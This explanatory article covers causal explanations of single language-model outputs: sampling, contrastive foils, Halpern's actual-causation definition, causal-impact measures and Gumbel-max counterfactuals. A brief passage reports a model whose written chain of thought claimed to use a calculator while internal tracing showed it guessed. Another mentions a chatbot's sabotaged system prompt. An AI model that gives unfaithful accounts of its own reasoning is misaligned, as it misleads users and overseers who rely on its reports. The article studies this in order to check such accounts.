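# Explaining a single AI model output: causal accounts of individual responses and whether they can be checked

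## What does it mean to explain one response of a language model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots and AI agents are language models with additional software around them. When a model gives a particular response, such as a diagnosis or a refusal, people often want to know why. A causal account answers this by claiming that certain factors caused the response. Researchers look for these factors in the text the model received, its written reasoning, its internal computations and the explanation it gives when asked. The resulting accounts may disagree.

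Suppose a library runs a chatbot on its website. The library has told the model to answer in as few words as possible and has given it a copy of the notice on the library's door. According to the notice, the library closes at 6 p.m. on weekdays and 4 p.m. on Saturdays, but from 1 June to 31 August it closes an hour earlier on weekdays. A visitor types, "It's Friday 5 June. When do you close?" The model writes a line of working (5 June is in the summer period, so 6 becomes 5) and then its response, "5 p.m."

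One could explain the chatbot's response by pointing to the sentence about summer hours in the notice, or to the line of working, which ends in the number that the response repeats. An engineer who can inspect the network might point to a group of internal values that rose when the model processed "5 June" and that also rise on other mentions of summer. The visitor could also ask the chatbot, which might reply that it checked her date against the summer timetable.

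All four answers could be true together, as stages of one process and a correct report of it, but some could also be true while others are false. The network may have computed 5 before the model wrote any working, and the reply about the timetable may be a guess at how such answers are usually produced. An overview by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the question "Why did the AI do that?" has many answers.

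### How a model produces a response

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. The context is everything a model has received before it produces a token. In the library case, this includes the instruction, the notice, the visitor's question and whatever the model has already written. Users seldom see all of the context, because the company running a chatbot often adds a hidden "system prompt". CSET describes a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, kept bringing up conspiracy theories about South Africa because someone had sabotaged its system prompt, so users could not have found the cause in their own questions.

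To get the next token, the system runs the network once over the context, which is called a forward pass. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector at the end of the visitor's question can pick up "an hour earlier" from the notice. The MLP processes the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector already at each position. Later layers can use this running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

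Activations are the numbers a model computes during a forward pass, and they vary with the context. The weights, set during training, stay the same across contexts and determine the activations each context produces. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable concept.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Inside the network they found active features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When they suppressed these features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento". So part of the cause of a response can be inside the network, where someone reading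 only the text would not find it. However, the team reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

At the end of a forward pass the network has a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens.

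The system then samples the next token. Suppose "5" has probability 0.90 at the decisive moment, "6" has 0.07, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.03. The system draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "5" if the number is below 0.90, or "6" if it lies between 0.90 and 0.97. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes sampling as a function of the probabilities and the random number. Once the random numbers are fixed, the context determines the whole response. Operators can also discard improbable tokens before the draw, or skip the draw and always take the most likely token.

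This makes chance one of the possible causes. If the draw had been 0.95, the visitor would have read "6 p.m.", even with the same notice and the same probabilities from the model.

Each new token joins the context for the next forward pass, so a model can write intermediate steps and use them later. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought, and the line of working about the summer period is a short example. The step from Dallas to Texas happened within the forward pass and was not written out.

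### One event or a general tendency

Suppose the visitor had added, "I think it's 5," and engineers had tested such remarks on the library's chatbot. The model produces "5 p.m." in 70 of 100 runs without the remark and in 90 of 100 with it, so the remark increases the model's tendency to answer "5 p.m." It would be natural to tell the visitor that she got this answer because she suggested it.

This may be false. The 70 and the 90 must overlap in at least 60 of every 100 runs, however the random draws fall, and in those runs the response is "5 p.m." with or without her remark. In some of them, the model may have worked out the time from the notice without using the remark. We can't tell from the two percentages whether hers was one of those runs.

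Philosophers distinguish token causation, which holds between particular events, from type causation, which holds between kinds of events (*The Metaphysics of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). "Token" here does not mean a piece of text. In Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, Elliott Sober gives the example of Harry, who smokes and has a heart attack. Smoking raises the risk of heart attacks, but something else may have caused Harry's.

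An event can also cause an outcome that events of its kind usually prevent. Suppose a squirrel kicks a golf ball that is rolling towards the hole. The kick lowers the ball's chance of going in, but the ball ricochets and drops in anyway, and the kick caused this. Sober compares the squirrel with a gardener's defoliant that lowers a plant's chance of survival. The plant happens to survive, but nobody would say the defoliant caused it to. The probabilities look alike in the two cases, so Sober doubts that probabilities alone can define the cause of a single event. Theories of causation differ on what else a definition needs.

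Tendencies are still evidence about individual events. Sober argues that the more strongly smoking promotes heart attacks, the more support there is for the claim that it caused Harry's, and that the relevant population should be as narrow as our knowledge of Harry allows. People of his age, weight and diet make a better comparison than American adults in general. With a language model, we can narrow the population much further, to repeated runs on exactly the same context. An average over a thousand other people's questions is more like the figure for American adults.

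Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output significantly harms them. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, presume that such an explanation would have to cover why the system produced that output for that person. A description of how the system usually behaves would not explain that.

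### Rather than what?

"Why 5 p.m.?" is an incomplete question because it doesn't specify an alternative. If the visitor means "why 5 p.m. rather than 6 p.m.?", the sentence about summer hours is a good answer. If she means "rather than 4 p.m.", that sentence doesn't help, and the answer is that she asked about a Friday and not a Saturday. If she means "rather than a friendly full sentence", the answer is that the chatbot was instructed to be brief.

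The foil is the alternative that did not happen. Lipton's *Making a Difference* shows how changing the foil can turn a good explanation into a bad one. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but it won't explain why India had a famine rather than another country with the same drought. For that, one might cite India's failure to store food. Lipton proposes, roughly, that an explanation should cite a cause that made the difference, something present in the actual case with no counterpart in the foil. The library's notice as a whole fails this test as an explanation of why the model answered 5 rather than 6, because the model would have needed the notice to produce a correct "6 p.m." in winter as well.

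Training is the extreme case because it is a cause of everything a model writes, much as oxygen is a cause of every fire. According to CSET, two training processes combined in April 2026 to make OpenAI's GPT models strangely persistent in bringing up goblins. This explains why those models, rather than earlier ones, kept mentioning goblins, but not why a goblin appeared in one reply rather than in the reply before it.

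Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) point out in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* that people rarely state the foil, the alternative they are comparing the outcome with, so listeners have to infer it. Two investigators who name different causes of the same response may therefore be answering different questions, and it helps to rule this out before treating their accounts as conflicting.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, built the foil into the measurement. Their example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the older model GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary methods for scoring the influence of each input word tend to pick out "from", the word just before the output. This is correct in a way, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it is hardly what anyone wants to know. Asked about "barking" rather than "crying", the contrastive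 version points to "dog". For "barking" rather than "walking" it points to "stop". One of their scores for an input word $x_i$ is

$$S(x_i) = \big[q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(f \mid x) - q(f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

where $t$ is the token the model produced, $f$ is the foil, $q$ is the model's output for a token, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with $x_i$ blanked out. The score is high when erasing the word hurts the actual output more than it hurts the foil.

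They tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines which word ought to matter. In "Katherine can't help herself", the choice of "herself" over "himself" should depend on "Katherine". The contrastive scores generally matched the grammatical evidence better than the ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. This is good evidence that stating a foil makes explanations more sensible to a reader, but weaker evidence about the model, because the test assumes that GPT-2 relies on the same word a grammarian would.

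### Plausible and faithful accounts

This test confuses two properties, which researchers call plausibility and faithfulness. An account is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and faithful if it matches the factors that actually operated in the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a third property, utility, which is whether the account helps its reader do something, such as decide when to rely on the model. Sun warns that a readable and persuasive account can misstate the process behind an output and so give people unwarranted confidence.

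An explanation can be plausible but false. Suppose that, in the library case, the 5 in "5 June" had led the model to answer "5 p.m." and the timetable had played no part. The answer would still be correct, and "I checked your date against the summer timetable" would still sound plausible, but it would be false. The faithful explanation, that the model picked up the 5 from the date, would strike most people as silly. It would matter more to the library, though, because the library could then expect a wrong answer on 9 June.

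A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave a response, and a persistent concern is that it can be plausible without being faithful to how the model produced the response. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models makes their self-explanations plausible by default, and that most evaluations had checked little besides plausibility. Written reasoning can also be plausible but unfaithful. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news account of the Anthropic research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a hard problem on which the model's chain of thought described using a calculator, while the researchers' trace of its internal computation showed that it had guessed. That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the trace, and Lindsey and colleagues treat their traces as hypotheses, which they test by changing activations in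 the model itself.

A faithful account can still leave out much of what happened. Sun describes all explanations of language models as simplified approximations of what happens inside them. The explanation "because of the summer sentence" leaves out almost everything the network did, but it may still be the right answer to "why 5 rather than 6?"

### Running the model again

To find out why a friend took a job, we can ask her or look at what similar people chose. We cannot put her back into the same morning, with the same memories but without the phone call from her sister, to see whether she still accepts. Lipton observes that a controlled experiment is always a substitute for a better one that we cannot perform. We would like to compare Smith, who fell ill, with Smith as he would have been had he stayed healthy, but we have to compare him with another person, Jones, instead.

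An investigator can come close to the better experiment with a language model by loading the same weights, supplying the same context without the sentence about summer hours, and seeing what comes out. Investigators can also change the model's internals and observe the effect. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists several advantages over studying brains: researchers can record from every neuron as often as they like, switch neurons off or force them on, and share the identical network with colleagues, whereas no two brains have the same neurons.

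Randomness complicates this because, as Goethals and colleagues point out, running a system again on the same prompt may change the output in the way one hoped to explain. An investigator who deletes the summer sentence, runs the model once and gets "6 p.m." has not yet shown that the deletion made the difference. If the original random numbers are still available, she can in principle reproduce the first response exactly and then change one thing. Otherwise, each run is a new random draw, and she learns how often this context leads to "5 p.m.", which is again a tendency, though a very narrow one.

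The advantage therefore lasts only as long as someone keeps the weights of the exact model version that produced the response, the complete context (including its hidden parts), and the sampling conditions. These conditions are the temperature, the rule for picking tokens and, ideally, the random numbers. When a company retires the model or the logs are incomplete, some of these experiments are no longer possible.

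The software around the model can also affect the response. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, many users noticed that it would not criticise China's ruling party. According to CSET, the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran them independently, because a separate layer of software had been filtering or rewriting the responses. An investigator who had kept only the weights and the prompt could not have reproduced the refusal.

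## What makes something a cause of one particular response?

Under the simplest theory of causation, a factor caused a response if the response would have been different without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and rerunning a model without one sentence applies it. The test checks a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had a factor been different. If the library's chatbot answers "6 p.m." once someone deletes the sentence about summer hours, that sentence was a cause of the original answer, "5 p.m."

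The test fails in some ordinary cases. To set random sampling aside, suppose the operator has set the model to take the most likely token every time, so that the same context always gives the same response.

### When deleting a cause changes nothing

A visitor asks a museum's chatbot when the museum closes. Before the model answers, the software looks up the museum's leaflet and a page from its website and adds them to the context. Both give the closing time as 5 p.m., and the model answers "5 p.m."

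An investigator deletes the leaflet and runs the model again. The answer is still "5 p.m." She puts the leaflet back and deletes the web page, and the answer stays the same. By the but-for test, neither document caused the answer. Yet when she deletes both, the model replies that it doesn't know, so the answer came from the documents. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Two or more factors were each enough for the outcome, so removing only one makes no difference.

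Suppose that the museum is famous and the model learned its closing time in training. The software supplies only the leaflet, and the model copies the hour from it. Without the leaflet, the model would have recalled the same hour, so the but-for test fails again. This time, though, only the leaflet produced the answer, and the model's memory was a backup. Philosophers call this preemption. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect too, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but nearly everyone wants to say that her throw broke it.

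The difference matters to the museum when its hours change. If the model copies from the leaflet, the museum can correct the answer by printing a new one, but if the model ignores the leaflet and answers from memory, a new leaflet may not change the answer. The museum can't find out which is happening by deleting the leaflet, because the model answers "5 p.m." either way.

### Halpern's definition

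In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation for single events that was meant to handle such cases, and Halpern simplified it in a 2015 paper. The definition applies to a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and the equations determine each of the rest from other variables. No variable depends on itself, even indirectly. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone, so it can change only that variable and the variables that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

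For the museum's two documents, let $L$ be 1 if the leaflet is in the context and 0 if not, and let $P$ be defined the same way for the web page. Let $R$ be 1 if the response is "5 p.m." and 0 if not. The equation is $R = L \lor P$, where $\lor$ means "or".

A set of variables $X$ with actual values $x$ is a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

1. $X$ really had the values $x$, and $\varphi$ really occurred.
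2. There are other values $x'$ for $X$, and a set $W$ of other variables with actual values $w$, such that $\varphi$ does not occur when someone sets $X$ to $x'$ and holds $W$ at $w$. The set $W$ may be empty.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

Halpern writes the second condition as

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi$$

The second condition, the most important one, extends the but-for test by letting the investigator hold some facts fixed as they actually were while she changes the suspected cause. If she holds nothing fixed, this is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause still counts as a cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant details from the cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

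In the two-document case, setting $L$ to 0 leaves $R$ at 1, whether or not we freeze $P$, and the same holds for $P$. Setting both to 0 makes $R$ 0. The cause is therefore the pair, and each document is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He treats a forest fire the same way when a dropped match and a lightning strike would each have been enough to start it, and he notes that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. If the operator had instead told the model to give a time only if two sources confirm it, deleting either document would change the response, and each would be a cause by itself.

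Preemption needs a richer model. If we write only that the response is "5 p.m." when the model has the leaflet or knows the hour, we get the same equation as for two documents, and the leaflet and the memory come out as equal partners. The equations have to include what happened in between. Let $K$ be 1 if the model learned the hour in training, $C$ be 1 if it copies the hour from the leaflet, and $M$ be 1 if it recalls the hour from memory. With $\land$ for "and" and $\neg$ for "not", the equations are

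$$C = L, \qquad M = K \land \neg C, \qquad R = C \lor M$$

In the actual run the model copied and did not recall, so $C$ was 1 and $M$ was 0.

| Change | Held at its actual value | Copies? | Recalls? | Answers "5 p.m."? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the leaflet | nothing | no | yes | yes |
| Remove the leaflet | "does not recall" | no | no | **no** |
| Remove the training knowledge | nothing | yes | no | yes |
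| Remove the training knowledge | "does not recall" | yes | no | yes |

The second row shows that the leaflet is a cause. No choice of what to freeze gives the same result for the knowledge from training, so that knowledge is neither a cause of this response nor part of one.

One could reach the same conclusion by tracing the process that led to the response. *From Type to Token* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza, 2026) cites the philosopher Ned Hall's argument that "causation" covers two concepts, dependence and production. The leaflet produced the answer, although the answer did not depend on it. Halpern's definition identifies production by testing for dependence while holding the backup idle.

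The experiment in the second row is difficult to run on a real language model, because recall happens inside the network and nobody can freeze it by editing the prompt. The investigator would also have to know that the model did not recall the hour in the actual run. If the network copies and recalls at the same time, the right equation is $M = K$ rather than $M = K \land \neg C$, and the leaflet is only part of a cause, as in the two-document case. Whether a response is a case of preemption or overdetermination depends on facts about the network's internal backups that its outputs may not reveal.

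The word "actual" in the second condition marks the main difference from the earlier versions, which sometimes let the investigator set other variables to values they never had. Halpern shows that this can give odd results, using a vote in which candidate A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none. Under the earlier versions, the two people who voted for B helped to cause A's victory, because if eight of A's voters had switched to C, A would have led C by only 9 votes to 8, and a single B voter could have forced a tie by choosing C. The 2015 definition does not let the investigator assume that switch, because those eight people actually voted for A.

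### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

Halpern's definition determines only whether a factor is a cause, but people often want to know how much it contributed. An older measure, the degree of responsibility, is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables one must change before the outcome depends on the factor. Each of the museum's two documents has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If ten documents had given the same hour, each would have 1/10.

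Pearl's measures use probabilities instead. Let $c^*$ be the factor's actual value, $c'$ an alternative, $y^*$ the actual outcome, and $Y_{c'}$ the outcome when someone sets the factor to $c'$. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would have been different without the factor, given that both occurred:

$$PN = P(Y_{c'} \neq y^* \mid C = c^*, Y = y^*)$$

The probability of sufficiency starts from cases where neither occurred and asks how likely the outcome would be if someone introduced the factor:

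$$PS = P(Y_{c^*} = y^* \mid C = c', Y \neq y^*)$$

When the web page is also present, the leaflet's necessity is 0. Its sufficiency is 1, because a chatbot that had neither document would have answered "5 p.m." if given the leaflet. A third measure, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), is the probability that the outcome would occur with the factor and would not occur without it.

None of these has anything like Halpern's freezing. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, use an invented bank to show the problem this creates. The bank rejects all women outright and checks credit only for men. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. It would also have rejected a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But if we freeze the fact that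 Alice never failed a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was the cause of the rejection.

They then make the bank less consistent. It checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It approves 90% of the women who pass, all the men who pass and 5% of the men who fail. The PNS of Alice's gender is $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$, the chance that, if she were a man, the bank would have checked her credit, failed her and approved her anyway. For her credit it is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. By this measure, credit is four times as important as gender, even though the bank never checks most women's credit.

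Their own measure, probabilistic causal impact, combines Pearl's two questions with Halpern's freezing. The computer repeats the following steps many times:

1. It draws random values for everything the causal model leaves to chance.
2. It picks a set of suspected causes that includes the factor of interest, and a set of other variables to freeze at their actual values.
3. It runs the causal model twice with the same random values, once with the suspected causes as they were and once with alternatives.
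4. It scores 1 if the first run reproduces the outcome and the second overturns it, and 0 otherwise.

The factor's score is based on the average, so it measures how often the dependence appears across many choices of frozen variables. Halpern's definition requires only that at least one choice reveal it. Alice's gender now scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199, which puts them in the right order.

The gap between gender and credit is small, however. Urbaniak and colleagues want credit to get some of the score because the bank might have checked Alice. But their figures imply that more than three quarters of credit's score comes from runs in which the bank would not have checked her and the method changed her gender and credit together. Changing one factor at a time gives gender a score about four times credit's. Gender ranks first either way, but the size of the scores depends a good deal on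 which combinations the analyst tries. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a design choice and recommend checking whether the results hold under others.

### What it costs to find the causes

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value was a cause is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that every known method needs an exponentially growing search in the worst case. Each variable can be changed, frozen or left to follow its equation, so $n$ variables allow about $3^n$ combinations.

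In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) compute every minimal cause of a neural network's prediction under Halpern's 2015 definition. Their networks are far smaller than language models. The inputs are yes-or-no variables, and a causal model supplied in advance describes how they affect one another.

In one worked example, a network rates a loan applicant's risk at 0.66, above the bank's threshold of 0.5. The applicant has high expenses and negative cashflow. Changing the expenses lowers the rating to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Changing only the cashflow doesn't bring the rating below the threshold, because in this causal model the change also gives the applicant an unsecured debt. Changing the cashflow while keeping the applicant free of unsecured debt brings the rating below the threshold, so negative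 cashflow is also a cause.

Their algorithm saves time by computing limits on the network's output for whole groups of combinations and discarding any group in which the prediction can't change. With a three-minute limit per run, it finished every run with up to 28 variables (about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ combinations). A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. Trying every combination stopped working beyond 20 variables. With 10 variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units had little effect on the running time.

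There were several minimal causes in 68.7% of the completed runs, exactly one in 13.0% and none in 18.3%. So even with a complete causal model, a definition of cause and enough time to search, a prediction usually doesn't have exactly one minimal cause. Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that flags households receiving US food assistance for review. When they ignored the dependencies among the inputs, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found were spurious according to their causal model.

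Approximate methods can be used in more cases than exact ones. The method in *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) needs no equations, which is closer to the situation of someone who can rerun a language model but has no equations for it. It does need a way to check whether the outcome still occurs after a given intervention, and a rule for guessing which interventions come close to cancelling the outcome. The search may miss causes. In a benchmark by Urbaniak and colleagues, exact enumeration ran out of time at about 17 variables, while sampling continued to somewhere between 73 and 145. Sampling can also miss a cause if only a rare combination reveals it.

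A one-page leaflet contains several hundred tokens, too many for an exact search that treats each token as a variable. Investigators therefore have to treat whole sentences or documents as single variables.

### Which variables?

The choice of variables can change the answer, even when nobody disagrees about how the chatbot behaves. Return to the two documents, and suppose an analyst writes

$$R = L \lor B, \qquad B = \neg L \land P$$

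where $B$ means that the model falls back on the web page because it has no leaflet. These equations predict the same response as $R = L \lor P$ for every combination of documents, so no deletion experiment can separate them. But now we can freeze $B$ at 0 and remove the leaflet, and the answer disappears. The leaflet becomes the only cause, and the web page isn't even part of one.

Halpern does the same with the forest fire and argues that this is a feature of his definition. He says that the variables in a model express what we care about, and that someone who includes $B$ cares whether the fire was due to the lightning. Delbianco and colleagues cite the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's similar view that the correct causal model depends on which background possibilities one holds fixed.

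This reply seems right for forest fires but incomplete for language models. If the network checks the leaflet first and uses the web page only as a fallback, $B$ stands for something real that an investigator could in principle find and freeze. If it doesn't, the claim that the leaflet alone caused the answer is a product of the notation. An analyst who adds an internal variable is therefore making a claim about the network and needs some evidence for it. How finely to divide the prompt depends more on the purpose of the question.

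### Which alternatives?

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that structural equations are not enough to define causation, and proposed adding a theory of what happens by default. Suppose the museum's operator has told the model to stay polite even when visitors are rude, and a polite visitor gets a polite reply. Halpern's 2015 definition implies that the instruction was part of the cause, because the reply would have been rude if the instruction had been missing and the visitor had been rude. Many people would reject this, since nobody was rude.

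The proposed repair considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. The instruction then no longer counts as a cause if rude visitors are unusual, but it may still count if the chatbot gets abuse all day.

Normality can also correct for a poor choice of variables. Suppose a search tool can consult either the leaflet or the web page, and it picks the leaflet. Both give 5 p.m., so the tool's choice made no difference to the answer. But if the analyst uses separate variables for "consulted the leaflet" and "consulted the web page", she can freeze the second at "no" and switch the tool's choice to the web page. The model then gets no document, and the choice counts as a cause. Halpern discusses an example with the same structure, in which a train can take either of two tracks that later rejoin. He excludes the result because it is abnormal for a train not to go left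 when the switch points left.

But this reasoning also casts doubt on the verdict on preemption. To show that the leaflet caused the answer, we imagined a model that had learned the hour, had no leaflet and still failed to recall the hour, which looks abnormal too. One could reply that models often fail to recall things they have learned, whereas a search tool that picks a page and reads nothing is broken. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about normal behaviour that the equations don't contain.

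"Normal" can also mean either what is typical or what morality, law, policy or proper functioning requires, a distinction Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) make in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*. They review experiments in which people attributed more causation to abnormal events than to normal ones. If a misprinted leaflet leads the chatbot to answer "7 p.m.", people will blame the misprint and not the instruction to answer from documents, although the wrong answer depended on both. Blaming the misprint is sensible for deciding what to fix, but it doesn't show that the misprint had a larger effect inside the network.

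Finally, the investigator has to choose what replaces the suspected cause. In the original museum case, deleting the leaflet changed nothing. If the investigator instead edits the leaflet to give 6 p.m. and leaves the web page alone, the model may reply that its sources disagree. The leaflet then passes the but-for test by itself, which it failed when it was deleted. Under Halpern's definition, the values a variable can take are part of the causal model, so each result is correct for its own model. Urbaniak and colleagues require the analyst to specify how likely each alternative value is. They recommend alternatives that the causal model could plausibly produce and that were chosen without looking at the outcome. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. For the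 museum, editing the leaflet is probably the more useful test if the opening hours are about to change, and deleting it is probably more useful if the museum is thinking of withdrawing the leaflet.

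## What would the model have said otherwise, when its output is partly random?

The but-for test is harder to apply when a model samples its tokens, because repeated runs without the suspected cause can give different responses. The investigator then has to decide which one to compare with the original.

Suppose the library's notice leaves Friday's closing time unclear. A visitor asks about Friday and adds, "I think it's 5." When the model reaches the hour, it gives "5" a probability of 0.6, "6" a probability of 0.3 and "7" a probability of 0.1, and the system draws "5". An investigator deletes the visitor's remark and runs the model again up to the same point. The probabilities are now 0.3 for "5", 0.6 for "6" and 0.1 for "7". Would the system still have drawn "5" if the visitor hadn't mentioned her guess?

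### Three measures of an effect

Researchers measure the effect of such a change in three ways, which can give different results.

They can compute the probability of the original response in the changed context. Here it falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If the response $y$ has many tokens, the investigator feeds them to the model one after another and adds up the logarithms of their probabilities in the changed context $x'$:

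$$\log p(y \mid x') = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

This requires no random draws but concerns only the exact wording. If someone deletes the library's instruction to be brief, "5 p.m." becomes very unlikely because the model now writes full sentences, though it may still give the same hour in all of them.

Researchers can also have the model generate many new responses and record how often each one occurs. In the example, about 30% of the new responses are "5", 60% are "6" and 10% are "7". This shows what the model tends to say instead, but with longer responses, researchers have to decide which ones count as the same. They resample reasoning steps in a similar way.

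The third measure is the response the same random draw would have given in the changed context. The investigator holds the draw at its actual value, much as Halpern's definition lets her hold other facts fixed. This comes closest to the visitor's question, which is about her own conversation. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, stress that a counterfactual concerns the text the model already wrote, whereas fresh runs after an intervention produce unrelated new texts.

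### What counts as the same draw?

The simple sampler from the first section draws one number between 0 and 1. If the tokens are ordered 5, 6, 7, then "5" covers 0 to 0.6, so the number drawn in the visitor's conversation must have been below 0.6. Without her remark, "5" covers 0 to 0.3 and "6" covers 0.3 to 0.9. Half of the numbers below 0.6 would then still give "5", the other half would give "6", and none would give "7".

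The order of the tokens doesn't affect their probabilities, but it can affect which token a given number produces once the remark is deleted. If the order is 5, 7, 6, deleting the remark makes some of the numbers that gave "5" give "7" instead. If the sampler always puts the most probable token first, the deletion moves "6" to the front, where it takes up 0 to 0.6, and every number that gave "5" now gives "6".

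| Method | "5" | "6" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Same number, order 5, 6, 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Same number, order 5, 7, 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Same number, most probable first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same noise, Gumbel-max | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The last row belongs to a sampler described below. These samplers all match one another's probabilities, both with the remark and without it, so we couldn't tell them apart with any number of fresh runs. The probabilities therefore don't determine what this visitor would have read without the remark, but they do limit how often the answer could have stayed the same. "5" comes up in 60 of 100 runs with the remark and 30 of 100 without it, so at most half of the draws that gave "5" with the remark could still have given it without the remark.

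*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI models that predict the results of actions. It proves that even if such a model gives the exact probability of each outcome under every action, its estimates of what would have happened in a particular case under a different action still contain an error that more data or a larger model cannot remove.

### The Gumbel-max method

To get a definite answer, one has to specify the sampler. Ravfogel's team and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, independently chose one called Gumbel-max. It takes the logarithm of each token's probability and adds a separate random number $g_v$ to each, drawn from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. The token with the highest total wins:

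$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v \big[\log p(v) + g_v\big]$$

This selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. For the counterfactual, the investigator puts in the new probabilities and keeps the old noise. The following draw is one of many that would have given the visitor "5":

| Token | Noise | Total with the remark | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 0.4 | **−0.11** | −0.80 |
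| "6" | 0.9 | −0.30 | **0.39** |
| "7" | −0.2 | −2.50 | −2.50 |

On this draw, the visitor would have read "6" without her remark. Deleting the remark lowers the total for "5" by 0.69 and raises the total for "6" by the same amount, so the output stays "5" only if the total for "5" was more than 1.39 above the total for "6" and more than 0.69 above the total for "7". Across all draws that give "5" with the remark, deleting it leaves the output at "5" in 1/2, changes it to "6" in 6/13 and changes it to "7" in 1/26.

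Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator so they can regenerate the noise exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from the text alone. At each position, their algorithm draws a total of score plus noise for the token in the text, then lower totals for all the other tokens. Subtracting the model's scores leaves a set of noise values that would have produced the text. Many other sets would have produced it too, and if the original system didn't use Gumbel-max, it used none of them.

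Chatzi's team had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up losing her crew and family. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh random noise, the wording differed after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical, but the story then diverged and Maeve was reunited with her lost love, so by the but-for test, the name Lyra was a cause of the sad ending.

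This is easy to overinterpret, because a small change in probabilities can replace one token, which changes the context for every later token. The noise is also tied to positions in the text. Once the new story is one token longer than the old one, noise that helped to choose one token is applied to its neighbour, and it no longer means much to say that the two stories share the same draw.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT2-XL that they had edited, using an existing technique, to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris, inferred the noise behind them, and ran the edited model with the same noise. It wrote Rome in 54.6% of cases and still wrote Paris in 45.4%. Other parts of the sentences also changed; in one, a visitor admiring the museum's artwork became a visitor exploring the city's attractions.

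The 45.4% doesn't measure how often the edited model would write Paris in a fresh run. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel method always raises the counterfactual probability of the token that originally appeared. In the library example, it raises the probability of "5" from 0.3 to 0.5.

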